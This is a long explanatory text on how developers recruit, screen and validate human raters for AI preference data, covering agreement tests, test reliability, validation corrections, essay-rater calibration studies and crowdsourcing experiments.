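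The raters differed from the research team in other respects. Among the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. To save money, they had only one rater judge most comparisons, so they usually could not tell whether another rater would have disagreed.

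### Anthropic's preference for good conversationalists

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowd workers held conversations with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

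The researchers began with US workers who had Amazon's "Masters" status. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers reviewed this group's conversations for sophistication and variety. They kept working with those who did well, and vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way. They banned a few people for very low-quality data but didn't select anyone for agreeing with the researchers' choices.

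They conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations probably also have better judgement about replies. This was practical because a researcher could assess someone's writing by reading a few conversations, without first working out the right answer to every comparison. But the method disadvantages people who ask plain, repetitive questions, who might be excellent judges of the answers and might also resemble many of the product's users.

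Bai and colleagues later compared choices on about 320 examples and found that Anthropic researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They called the agreement poor, but the reason isn't obvious. Some workers may have been careless, and others may have had different but defensible standards. Workers had also written the questions, so they may have known better than a researcher what they wanted from the answer. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 72.6% at OpenAI, which measured agreement between raters on different material.

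Part of the disagreement was probably random error that averaged out in training, since the largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. A few test items with dead links could have identified people who never checked, without requiring anyone to share the researchers' tastes, because whether a link works is a fact.

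Coyne places this study in the evidence category because the team hoped that diverse judgements would be informative together. Coyne also thinks the team's Slack channel partly defeated this aim, because discussing hard cases there made the workers' judgements less independent. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems, which is a much weaker form of influence.

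### What agreement screening can remove

The main objection to testing for agreement is that it removes reasonable people along with careless ones. A test with a pass mark of 80% might have 20 pairs, of which 15 have clear answers and five depend on how much crude humour a person will tolerate. An applicant who gets all 15 clear pairs right but disagrees with the designers about all five jokes scores 75% and fails. Another who shares the designers' sense of humour but makes three careless mistakes on the clear pairs scores 85% and passes.

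The test turns away people who would have disagreed with the other raters about crude humour, so those who pass will mostly agree about it in production. A reader of the data could mistake this for public agreement.

The objection is stronger if disagreement is related to raters' social groups, and there is some evidence that it is. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity, and every rater judged all 350 conversations. Agreement within racial and ethnic groups differed, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. On a standard reliability coefficient, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than raters in other groups did. On two measures of how concentrated answers were on one option, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

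That team removed 19 raters after the work was finished, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Both rules target a lack of effort, so a careful rater could have disagreed with everyone else about chatbot safety and stayed in the study.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found that a larger set of background traits predicted ratings. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could explain only a limited share because most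 of the variation was between requests.

Because these percentages are small, a person's age, sex and politics are weak predictors of how they will rate a particular request. A developer who screens for agreement and then tries to repair the loss by balancing the remaining raters across demographic groups may end up with a demographically varied team whose members all share the designers' opinions.

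Studies designed to record differences of opinion tend to avoid this problem from the start. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States, and gave them no guidelines on what made a response good. An agreement test would have removed some of the differences the study was meant to measure.

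### Inconsistency and dissent

A rater dissents by disagreeing with the key or with other raters, whereas an inconsistent rater gives conflicting answers to the same question. Someone who rates every crude joke as harmless may be consistent even if no other rater agrees. A filter for dissent would remove that person, whom a filter for inconsistency would keep.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference. In their clearest example, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three identical exchanges in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered help. In the data on harmful requests, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Across three pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent,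 16.7% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Because this was one person's judgement, some of the smaller gaps may reflect real differences in meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the other half would make the combined judgement stricter as well as less noisy.

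The headline figure probably adds together two results from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these are 28 requests, or 18.7%. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then have changed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, for which a small shift in scores can change the majority verdict, so fewer verdicts would probably change in an ordinary dataset.

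There is a deeper problem with how the simulation identified inconsistent raters. It didn't use repeated questions. Instead, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped the same person's ratings at random:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random groups of the same size

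A low ratio means that a rater scored requests on the same theme alike, but those requests were not equally harmful. Suppose one rater gives about 90 to everything that mentions self-harm, while another gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods. The second rater may have read more carefully, yet will tend to get a worse ratio. The filter may therefore have removed some people for distinguishing between requests on the same theme, which is closer to dissent than to inconsistency. This could help explain why the raters it kept were stricter.

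Repeating questions is a cleaner way to measure a rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. A 20-item screening test can easily measure whether applicants agree with the key, but it is too short to measure their consistency this way.

Consistent raters can still misunderstand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. To find the difference, a developer would have to ask raters to explain their choices, or else compare their responses to carefully chosen items.

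### When a developer wants its own policy applied

A developer can reply that it needs raters to apply its policy whether or not they agree with it. Suppose a bank decides that its chatbot must never recommend specific investments. A rater who finds the rule overcautious may have a reasonable opinion about banking, but if they therefore prefer answers that recommend investments, their ratings would train the chatbot to break the rule. Testing raters against the bank's own labels is a sensible way to find people who will apply its policy consistently from case to case.

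Coyne offers two arguments for giving raters this role. Companies have a legitimate interest in how their products address people, especially in matters of style such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame its raters' independent judgement if a chatbot causes harm by following company policy.

The reply is most convincing when the policy is written down. People of many backgrounds can learn a rule about investments and apply it even if they disagree with it. When the answer isn't clear from the instructions, applicants have to guess what the designers would prefer, and those who already think like the designers will guess best. Coyne expects such a process to favour people demographically similar to the designers. The instructions for InstructGPT called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless",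 and Coyne notes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion.

Before using a test, a developer can check for this by asking someone who has read the rules but had no part in writing the key to work out the answers. If that person can't get most of them, the developer needs to clarify the rules or drop the items.

Applying a policy consistently also doesn't make it good, and a developer who screens raters for agreement can't fairly present their ratings as independent judgements. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility, because the raters seem to have made the decision even though the company chose them because they would decide as it wished.

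Coyne proposes dividing the work and choosing raters separately for each part. Designers could set the tone and select raters who follow it. People with medical knowledge could check dosages, and a sample of the community could judge what is offensive. For politically controversial choices, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne recommends a representative group with real authority. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a company's product should refuse to say so is also a question of democratic legitimacy. Separate groups would cost more than one team with one test, and someone would still have to decide what to do when the experts call an answer accurate but the community finds it offensive.

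## How reliable a short test is, and how it is validated

Even with a sound answer key, luck partly decides who passes a short test. Suppose applicants compare ten pairs of AI answers, each with one right choice, and need eight correct to pass. An applicant's true accuracy, p, is the share they would get right if the supply of such pairs never ran out. The chance of passing is the chance of getting exactly eight, nine or ten right:

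P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

Someone who guesses (p = 0.5) passes about 5% of the time, someone with a true accuracy of 70% passes 38% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 90% passes 93% of the time.

The make-up of the team also depends on who applies. Suppose 20% of applicants guess, 50% are mediocre raters with 70% accuracy, and 30% are strong raters with 90%. Of 1,000 applicants, about 481 pass: 279 strong raters, 191 mediocre ones and 11 guessers. Strong raters are then 58% of the team and mediocre ones 40%. The test screens out 95% of the guessers but passes more than a third of the mediocre raters. Average accuracy rises from 72% among applicants to 81% on the team.

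The same arithmetic applies to Meta's preference test for Llama 2, which required candidates to match the staff's choices on at least 27 of 31 questions. A candidate who would match the staff on 80% of all such questions would have had about a 23% chance of passing. One who would match them on 90% would have had an 81% chance, so about one in five candidates who agreed with the staff that closely would fail.

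### Length, difficulty and the pass mark

Chance affects the score less on a longer test. For a person with true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a ten-item score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. With 40 items it is about 6 points. The table shows how the three groups of applicants fare under different rules.

| Test | Guessers who pass | Mediocre raters who pass | Strong raters who pass | Strong raters' share of those admitted |
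|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 8 to pass | 5% | 38% | 93% | 58% |
| 10 items, 9 to pass | 1% | 15% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 items, 16 to pass | 0.6% | 24% | 96% | 71% |
| 40 items, 32 to pass | 0.01% | 11% | 98% | 84% |

Raising the pass mark from eight to nine improves the team about as much as doubling the length of the test, but it turns away 26% of the strong raters instead of 7%. A developer who needs 100 raters would have to test about 336 people, up from 208. A longer test avoids that loss but takes applicants more time. At 10 to 15 minutes per pair of research reports, 40 pairs would take roughly seven to ten hours.

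Retakes make a test easier to pass by luck. A mediocre rater's chance of passing the ten-item test rises from 38% with one attempt to 62% with two, when each attempt uses fresh items. Combining both attempts into one 20-item score, with the pass mark still at 80%, would lower the chance to 24%.

Item difficulty can matter as much as length. If the ten pairs are so easy that mediocre raters get 90% right and strong raters 98%, the test hardly separates them, because 93% of the mediocre group and nearly all of the strong group pass. If the pairs are so hard that mediocre raters can only guess while strong raters get 85% right, 5% of the mediocre group and 82% of the strong group pass. Strong raters then make up 87% of those admitted. Ten pairs this hard do slightly better than 40 of the original ones.

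Good hard items are difficult to find, though, because experts often disagree on the pairs that mediocre raters get wrong, which makes the answer key more likely to be wrong too. Using only unambiguous examples, as the model-confidence researchers did, avoids that risk but may make the test too easy to separate good raters from mediocre ones.

The calculations also assume that items are independent. If all ten pairs depend on whether the applicant checks dates, the test is closer to one item asked ten times than to ten separate items.

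Psychologists summarise the effect of luck with a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In the example, the variance of applicants' true accuracy is 0.0196, and luck adds another 0.0182 to ten-item scores. Reliability is therefore 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.0182), or 0.52. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long:

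new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

With four times as many items, it rises to 0.81.

Reliability depends on the applicants as well as the items. If an eligibility filter kept out all the guessers, the remaining applicants would differ less from one another, and the reliability of the same ten items would drop from 0.52 to 0.36. A developer therefore can't assume that a reliability figure measured on an open crowd-work marketplace will hold for a group of lawyers.

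Finally, a developer who sets a pass mark still has to decide how accurate raters need to be. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* criticises people who run rating programmes for concentrating on measuring raters against a standard while neglecting to define one. A developer might decide, for example, that production raters need to be right 85% of the time because a reward model trained on worse data performs badly, but no pass mark on a ten-item test can guarantee that level of accuracy.

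### How to validate a test

All these figures are based on the assumption that the test and the production task require the same ability. Validation means checking that assumption. The developer first chooses a criterion, the measure of later rating quality that the test should predict. For pairwise comparisons, the criterion might be the share of a rater's production choices that match the verdicts of careful checkers. Speed and agreement with other raters are easier to record, but a test can predict either without predicting correctness.

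The developer tests candidates and records their exact scores, because pass/fail results don't distinguish eight right answers from ten. Candidates then do production work, and checkers work out the right answers for a random sample of it. The checkers shouldn't know anyone's test score, or they might be more lenient with raters they expect to be good. Ideally, they also shouldn't be the people who wrote the test's answer key, because both sets of answers would then share their biases and the test would seem to work even if it didn't.

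Each rater needs enough checked work to make the criterion reliable too. In the example, checking 50 items per person would give the criterion a reliability of 0.84 across the whole applicant pool, while checking only ten would leave it as unreliable as the test.

The validity coefficient, r, is the correlation between test scores and the criterion. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean that higher scorers do no better in production than lower scorers. If scores follow a bell curve and the developer admits the top 30%, those admitted will average about 1.16 × r standard deviations above all applicants on the criterion. If production accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team's accuracy will be about 2.3 points above the applicant average when r is 0.20, and about 4.4 points above it when r is 0.38.

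Small studies can't measure such coefficients precisely. With 45 raters, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with true values from about 0.24 to 0.69. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.20 from zero, a developer would need about 190 raters, more than many rating projects employ.

The last step is to repeat the study with new people and new items. Suppose a developer tries 100 items that have no relation to production accuracy. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about five of them will appear to predict it by chance. A test built from those five would appear to predict accuracy very well in the first group but would not predict it in a new one.

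### Admitting people who failed

Most developers can only study raters who passed, so they can see that some of them turned out badly but not how many rejected applicants would have done well. In the ten-item example, about 4% of rejected applicants are strong raters, 59% are mediocre and 36% are guessers. To measure these proportions in practice, a developer has to let some of the applicants who failed do the work.

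The US Army Air Forces did this on a large scale during the Second World War, using tests that the psychologist John Flanagan had developed to select aircrew. *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology* (Cucina and Bowling, 2016) describes a study in which the military sent 1,143 recruits to pilot training regardless of their scores. The normal rules would have excluded 42% of them. Recruits with higher scores were more likely to complete the training and less likely to have aircraft accidents.

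Of the recruits, 265, or 23%, qualified as pilots. About half of those who scored 7 on the nine-point scale qualified, and none who scored 1 did. If the Air Forces had trained only people who passed the test, they could not have known whether the low scorers would have failed the training.

The experiment is a better guide to designing a study than to predicting its results, because graduation from flight school is a clear outcome, while the quality of a preference judgement may be open to dispute. A developer can copy the design at much lower risk. They could pay 30 applicants who narrowly failed, and some who failed badly, to rate production items, then leave those ratings out of the training data.

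OpenAI came close to this design by using an unscreened group of raters for InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues did not compare that group's accuracy with the screened raters' accuracy on independently checked items.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in the test or the criterion weakens the correlation between them. In the example, the reliability is 0.52 for the test and 0.84 for a criterion based on 50 checked items. Even if both measured the same ability, their expected correlation would be √(0.52 × 0.84), or about 0.66, so an observed correlation of 0.60 would be a strong result.

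The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

With an observed correlation of 0.30, the corrected value is 0.30 / 0.66, or about 0.45. This is useful for researching whether two abilities are related, but it overstates how well the test will predict the criterion in practice, because applicants will take the real ten-item version, where chance affects their scores. To estimate the test's practical value, the developer should correct only for error in the criterion, which gives 0.30 / √0.84, or about 0.33.

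The correction depends on the errors in the two measures being random and unrelated. It does not remove errors that the test and the criterion share, such as a mistaken fact in a source that both the key writers and the checkers used. A shared error can inflate the correlation, and dividing by a number below 1 then inflates it further. Lower reliability estimates also produce larger corrections, so a careless underestimate can make a poor test look adequate.

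### Correcting for range restriction

The people who passed have more similar scores than the people who applied. This usually lowers the correlation between test scores and true accuracy among those who passed, an effect called range restriction. In the ten-item example, the correlation is 0.72 among all applicants but only 0.45 among those admitted. Both groups took the same test, but every admitted rater scored eight, nine or ten, so their scores vary too little to predict accuracy as well.

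If the developer selected people only on their test scores, the usual correction is:

corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among admitted raters, and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of admitted raters' scores. If r = 0.20 and u = 2, the corrected value is 0.40 / √1.12, or about 0.38. So a test that seemed nearly useless when only admitted raters were studied may have been moderately useful for selecting them.

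The formula assumes that the criterion rises with test scores along a straight line, including below the pass mark, where the developer has no data. It also assumes that criterion scores vary around that line equally at every test score. Neither assumption is quite true in the ten-item example, where u is about 2.5 and the corrected value is 0.78 instead of the true 0.72. This makes the test look slightly better than it is. Real data could violate the assumptions more seriously, for example if accuracy rose steeply up to a score of seven and then levelled off.

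When both corrections are necessary and the criterion's reliability was estimated from admitted raters, the developer should correct for unreliability first. They should also report the uncorrected coefficient so that readers can see how much the corrections changed it.

### What hiring research found about these corrections

Psychologists who study hiring have used these formulas for decades, and some overcorrected. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evidence on how well interviews, ability tests and other selection methods predict job performance. They lowered the average validity estimate by 0.10 to 0.20 for most of the methods that had ranked high in earlier summaries.

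The main problem was that researchers had often calculated u from a few predictive studies and applied it to every study in their collection, including concurrent ones. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance after hiring. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job. Employers didn't use the test to hire those people, so the range of their scores is usually only slightly restricted.

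In a European analysis of cognitive ability tests, for example, 20 of the 120 studies had usable estimates of u, which averaged 1.61. The researchers applied that average to all 120 studies and also corrected for error in the performance ratings. The two corrections together raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. According to Sackett and colleagues, 0.62 was too high because 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

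They also calculated how much restriction each kind of selection should cause. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on one test alone, the spread of scores on that test falls to 60% of its original value, so u is about 1.67. If the employer hires the top 30% on another measure that correlates 0.50 with the test, the spread falls only to 90%, and u is about 1.11. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.20 gives 0.32 with the first value of u and 0.22 with the second.

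A new screening test for existing raters usually resembles the second case. For example, the tests xAI gave its existing tutors in 2025 would need little or no correction unless they closely resembled its hiring tests. If a company replaces one preference test with a very similar one, the restriction could be large even though the company never used the new test for hiring. Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues underestimate how often this happens. When the amount of restriction is unknown, Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction and accepting that the estimate may be slightly low.

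Calculating u from a pass rate is also risky because developers rarely select on a single score. Sackett and colleagues cite data from 174 American colleges and universities, which admitted 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had selected only on SAT scores, u would have been 1.54. It actually averaged 1.2 because colleges also considered other information. Similarly, a staffing firm that accepts 30% of applicants based on CVs, interviews and a test can't treat 30% as the test's pass rate.

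In the revised estimates from hiring research, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest average validity, at 0.42. Job knowledge tests and work samples also ranked near the top, ahead of general measures of ability and personality. This suggests that a custom test made of trial ratings from the real project may predict performance better than a general assessment of reading and writing.

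The figures are a poor guide to how well a rating test will work. Most of the studies tested predictions of overall job performance, which can include teamwork and reliability as well as skill, whereas a rater may work alone for three weeks on one narrow task. Results also varied widely between workplaces. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimated validities ran from 0.18 to 0.66, so a developer who adopted such an interview because of its average validity of 0.42 could get a much lower one.

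### Tests for essay raters

Essay scoring is a closer parallel. Testing companies hire many people, often working from home, to apply a rubric to text. Before these raters start, they must match agreed scores on a set of sample essays, a step called calibration or certification.

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, studied this practice at ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for postgraduate study. Forty-five raters scored a calibration set of 75 responses to one retired writing question, then another 100 responses that stood in for normal scoring work. Experts had already set the correct score for every response.

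Raters who were more accurate on the calibration set were also more accurate on the other 100 responses. Longer calibration tests were more reliable and correlated more strongly with later accuracy, but Ricker-Pedley judged the correlation reasonable even for tests of ten responses. For 87% of raters, a ten-response test gave the same pass or fail result as the full 75-response test.

The 87% figure measures how often the short test gave the same verdict as the longer one, not the share of people who passed and then scored well afterwards. It also depends on how many people passed the long test. If 80% had passed, admitting everyone would have been 80% accurate. The ten responses were probably also among the 75, in which case the two results would partly match because the tests shared items.

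Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule, which failed raters who gave any score far from the correct one. This rule correlated better with later accuracy but classified raters much less accurately on short tests, perhaps because a short test often misses serious errors. A rater who makes a serious error on 5% of responses has a 60% chance of making none in ten responses, but only a 2% chance of making none in 75.

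The setup favoured the test because calibration and production used the same writing question under controlled conditions. Ricker-Pedley concluded that calibration was useful for screening but called for more research on pass marks and on ordinary scoring work.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examined ordinary work on a much larger scale, covering 1,329 people who had scored short written answers in American school tests in spring 2017. The company mixed answers that experts had scored into the raters' work without marking which ones they were. The analysis used 644,670 scores on these hidden checks, an average of about 485 per rater, so the criterion was unusually thorough.

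To qualify, raters had to match the expert score exactly, on a scale from 0 to 2, for at least seven of ten answers. They could try two sets of ten, and they failed a set if any of their scores was two points off. Without the two-point rule, a rater who was right only 60% of the time would have about a 62% chance of passing at least one set.

Test scores predicted later accuracy only slightly. In production, raters differed from the experts by an average of 0.15 points per answer. Raters who scored ten percentage points higher on the qualifying test had average errors at most about 0.01 points smaller. Those who had made a two-point error on one of the sets, but still qualified, later had average errors about 0.02 points larger than otherwise similar raters. The difference is modest, but it supports Ricker-Pedley's finding that serious errors are informative. Education, scoring experience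 and current work as a teacher did not predict accuracy.

The test may still have been useful despite these results. Everyone in the study had passed it, so range restriction would have weakened the relationship. They had also been trained, and supervisors used the hidden checks to give feedback, which may have helped weaker raters catch up. Differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 22% for differences between the answers they scored. Once a company has screened and trained its raters, it may gain more from sending difficult answers to a second person than from raising the pass mark.

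### When raters are inconsistent from item to item

Short tests work poorly when a rater does well on one item and badly on the next for no obvious reason. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* found this inconsistency among teachers and former teachers who scored videos of school lessons. Certification for such work often involves scoring just four or five videos. In the large American project that supplied the data, 56% to 83% of candidates passed within two attempts, depending on the rubric.

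The researchers measured the squared difference between each rater's score and an official score, then divided the variation in these errors by source: stable differences in accuracy between raters, differences in difficulty between videos, consistent trouble that some raters had with particular videos, and inconsistency that none of these explained. Stable differences between raters accounted for less than 10% of the variation, and in most of the data the unexplained part accounted for more than half.

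With V videos, the reliability of a rater's average error is:

reliability = rater variance / (rater variance + all other variance / V)

If raters account for the full 10%, five videos give a reliability of 0.36, and reaching 0.80 takes 36 videos. The true share was below 10%, so reaching 0.80 would take more than 36. Average errors were also about as large as, or larger than, the typical difference in quality between lessons, so the raters who passed were not reliably telling good lessons from bad ones.

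Scoring a lesson means weighing many events over 15 minutes or more, so it is more like judging a long research report than checking whether an answer names the right football team. For simple factual comparisons, stable differences between raters may be larger, and a short test may be more informative. A developer can test this by having a few dozen raters judge the same 40 checked items and calculating how much of the variation comes from differences between raters.

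Essay and lesson raters have an advantage over many people who rate AI outputs, because their rubrics and official scores usually come from specialists who have refined them over time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish add that large testing companies employ many experienced raters, some of them career raters, while AI projects often use smaller and less well-trained groups. One unusual rater can therefore do more damage in an AI project. But an AI project with a more mixed group of applicants also gains more from a test that removes the worst of them.

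### Separating a harsh rater from a weak output

A test that counts exact matches can reject people whose errors are easy to correct. An applicant who scores every summary one point below the answer key on a seven-point scale would have 0% exact agreement, yet would rank the summaries in the same order as the key. If the developer knew the applicant was consistently harsh, it could add a point to each score, and the scores would match the key.

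Statistical models can estimate this harshness. Linacre, Marr and Myford (1996), in *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating*, tried such a model on essay raters for an English test, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a version of it to OpenAI's news summaries. Their model, the many-facet Rasch model, gives the odds that an output will receive one score rather than the score just below it:

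log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the trait being rated, such as coherence, and ρ is the severity of the rater. The last term, τ_k, describes how readily that rater moves from one point on the scale to the next, so it can be used to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, and both δ and τ_k are zero. For a lenient rater with ρ = −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the chance of giving the higher of the two scores is 82%. For a severe rater with ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the chance is 62%. The summary's quality is the same in both cases, so in the model the difference comes from the raters.

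A developer can separate a rater's harshness from the quality of the outputs only if raters have judged some of the same material. If one person scored only model A's outputs, another scored only model B's, and B's scores were lower, the developer couldn't tell whether B was worse or its rater was harsher. If both had also scored the same 50 outputs, and the second person's scores on those were consistently a point lower, the developer could adjust for the difference. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having three to five raters judge each output, with enough overlap to connect all the raters. That is expensive for a project that normally pays for one judgement per item.

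Of the 15 raters in the summary data, three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters was also the only one who kept to the middle of the scale, and stood out so clearly that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommended looking more closely at that person's work. For larger projects, they suggest using the model's estimates to flag the most unusual 5% of raters for review and retraining.

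The adjusted ranking of the summarisation models is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model for each of the 19 sources of summaries because they could not estimate one that included the source as a factor. Comparing the sources therefore assumes that all 19 sets of estimates are on the same scale. Some estimates of how raters used the rating scale also came from small samples. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

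Scores adjusted for rater harshness can provide a fairer criterion for validating the test. Without the adjustment, a rater who happened to work mostly with harsh colleagues would seem to disagree with the consensus more than one who worked with moderate colleagues. The developer could also use the estimates of harshness to decide whom to train and whom to reject. A consistently harsh rater may need only an explanation of the scale, but no fixed adjustment can correct someone whose errors go in both directions.

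The model measures severity only relative to the other raters, so, like kappa, it can't detect a mistake they all make.

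## Whether a test on one labelling task predicts accuracy on another

Many raters do work that differs from the test they passed. A staffing firm may give every applicant the same assessment and then send those who pass to a dozen clients. The people who qualified for *QuALITY* by reading a long passage carefully could also take timed work that rewarded skimming. A good test is expensive to write, so developers have a reason to reuse one. Reuse makes sense only if performance on one task predicts performance on another to some degree, which is called transfer.

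### General ability, task-specific skill and luck

A simple model divides a person's score into three parts:

score = general ability and diligence + task-specific skill + error

General ability and diligence help with almost any rating work, because every task involves reading instructions and paying attention. Task-specific skill, such as spotting a wrong drug dose, helps with only one kind of work. Error is the part of a test score that comes from things that won't repeat, including lucky guesses and a bad night's sleep.

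Suppose general ability accounts for 30% of the variance in scores on every task, skill specific to that task for 40%, and random error for 30%, and that the three are independent. When people repeat a task, their general ability and specific skill both carry over, so their two scores correlate at 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. When they switch to an unrelated task, only general ability carries over, and the correlation is 0.30.

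If scores follow a bell curve and a developer admits the top 13% of applicants, those admitted score on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. Multiplying this by the correlation between test score and production accuracy gives their expected advantage in production. A correlation of 0.7 on the same task gives 1.14 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.3 on a different task gives 0.49. If production accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these advantages are about 11 and 5 points. The expected advantage is less than half as large when the task changes, but the test is still better than admitting people at random.

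Lengthening a test does little to improve how well it predicts accuracy on a different task. Making it four times as long raises its correlation with accuracy on the same task from 0.70 to 0.80, but with accuracy on a different task only from 0.30 to 0.34, because the extra items also measure the skill specific to the tested task more precisely. Four short tests on four different tasks take the same time and would correlate at 0.44 with accuracy on a fifth task, since the four task-specific skills partly average out. A developer who wants one test for many projects should therefore include several kinds of items.

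The strictness of a test also affects how much it improves the team. In this model, a test on the wrong task that admits only 20% of applicants improves the team by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for a test on the right task that admits 80%.

### Two tests on images of cattle

The percentages in the model are invented, and few experiments have tried the same tests on more than one task. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) reports one such experiment, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and images from cameras on livestock farms.

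In the easy task, workers decided whether a balloon-like object was visible near a cow's rear. The object is part of the membranes that surround a calf before birth. In the hard task, they decided whether one cow was mounting another. If not, they chose among four labels based on how many cows were in the image and whether anything hid part of them.

Each task had its own screening test. The balloon test had ten images, half of them showing the object, and a pass mark of eight. The mounting test had seven images and a pass mark of five. Someone guessing at random would pass the balloon test about 5% of the time and the mounting test about 0.5%, because the mounting test offered five possible answers per image instead of two.

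Morinaga and colleagues then compared people who had passed either test with an unfiltered group and with holders of Amazon's Masters badge. The production tasks had 2,000 balloon images and 1,085 mounting images. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers combined their answers in a vote weighted towards workers who seemed more accurate. The table shows how often the combined answer matched the researchers' own label, with the number of workers in brackets.

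| Production task | No filter | Masters badge | Passed balloon test | Passed mounting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon (easy) | 91.3% (194) | 94.4% (24) | 93.2% (26) | 96.4% (16) |
| Mounting (hard) | 64.5% (40) | 52.8% (26) | 71.7% (17) | 76.1% (19) |

The easy task was even easier than it appears from these figures. Most of the images showed no balloon, so a worker who always answered "no" would have been right 81% of the time. On the mounting task, always choosing the most common label would have given 43% accuracy.

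People who had passed the balloon test did better than the unfiltered group at labelling mounting cows, and those who had passed the mounting test did best on both tasks. Morinaga and colleagues had expected each test to be the best filter for its own task. They suggest that the tests measured something general, such as how diligently people answer, as well as task-specific skill.

The mounting test may have beaten the balloon test because it was stricter. Morinaga and colleagues don't report how many people failed each test, so the mounting test could have admitted a much smaller share of applicants. Some general component would still be necessary, because even a very strict test can't improve work on a task with which it has nothing in common. But the test and the task both used farm-camera images of cattle, so the shared component may have been partly skill at recognising cattle in poor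 images, which wouldn't help raters compare two chatbot answers.

The small size of the groups is a more serious problem. Morinaga and colleagues found that every filtered group differed significantly from the unfiltered one, but their chi-square test counted each label as an independent observation. Only 16 people passed the mounting test and then labelled balloon images, so their 2,000 labels were not independent. If one of them misunderstood what the membrane looked like, hundreds of labels could be wrong for the same reason.

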